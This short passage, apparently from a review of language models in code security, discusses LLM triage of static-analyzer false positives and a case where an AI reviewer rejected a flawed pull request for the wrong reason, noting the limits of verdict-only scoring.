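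Language models can also sort a scanner's alerts instead of searching the code themselves. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), two experts examined 50 randomly chosen warnings from real C and C++ projects and found that 43 were false. A language model given carefully selected context from the project correctly dismissed 37 of the 43, which would save a developer a lot of reading. However, the sample contained only seven real warnings, too few to show how often such a system would dismiss a real flaw. Sorting alerts also can't recover flaws that the scanner missed, and the scanners' low recall is the larger problem in most of the studies above.

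Finally, a reviewer can correctly judge a pull request insecure but give the wrong reason. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) describes a case in which the reviewer rejected a change with an authorisation flaw but reported a different issue. A test that scores only the verdict would count this as a success. A person who reads the report may find the real flaw while investigating, but an agent that repairs only what the report describes would leave that flaw in place.
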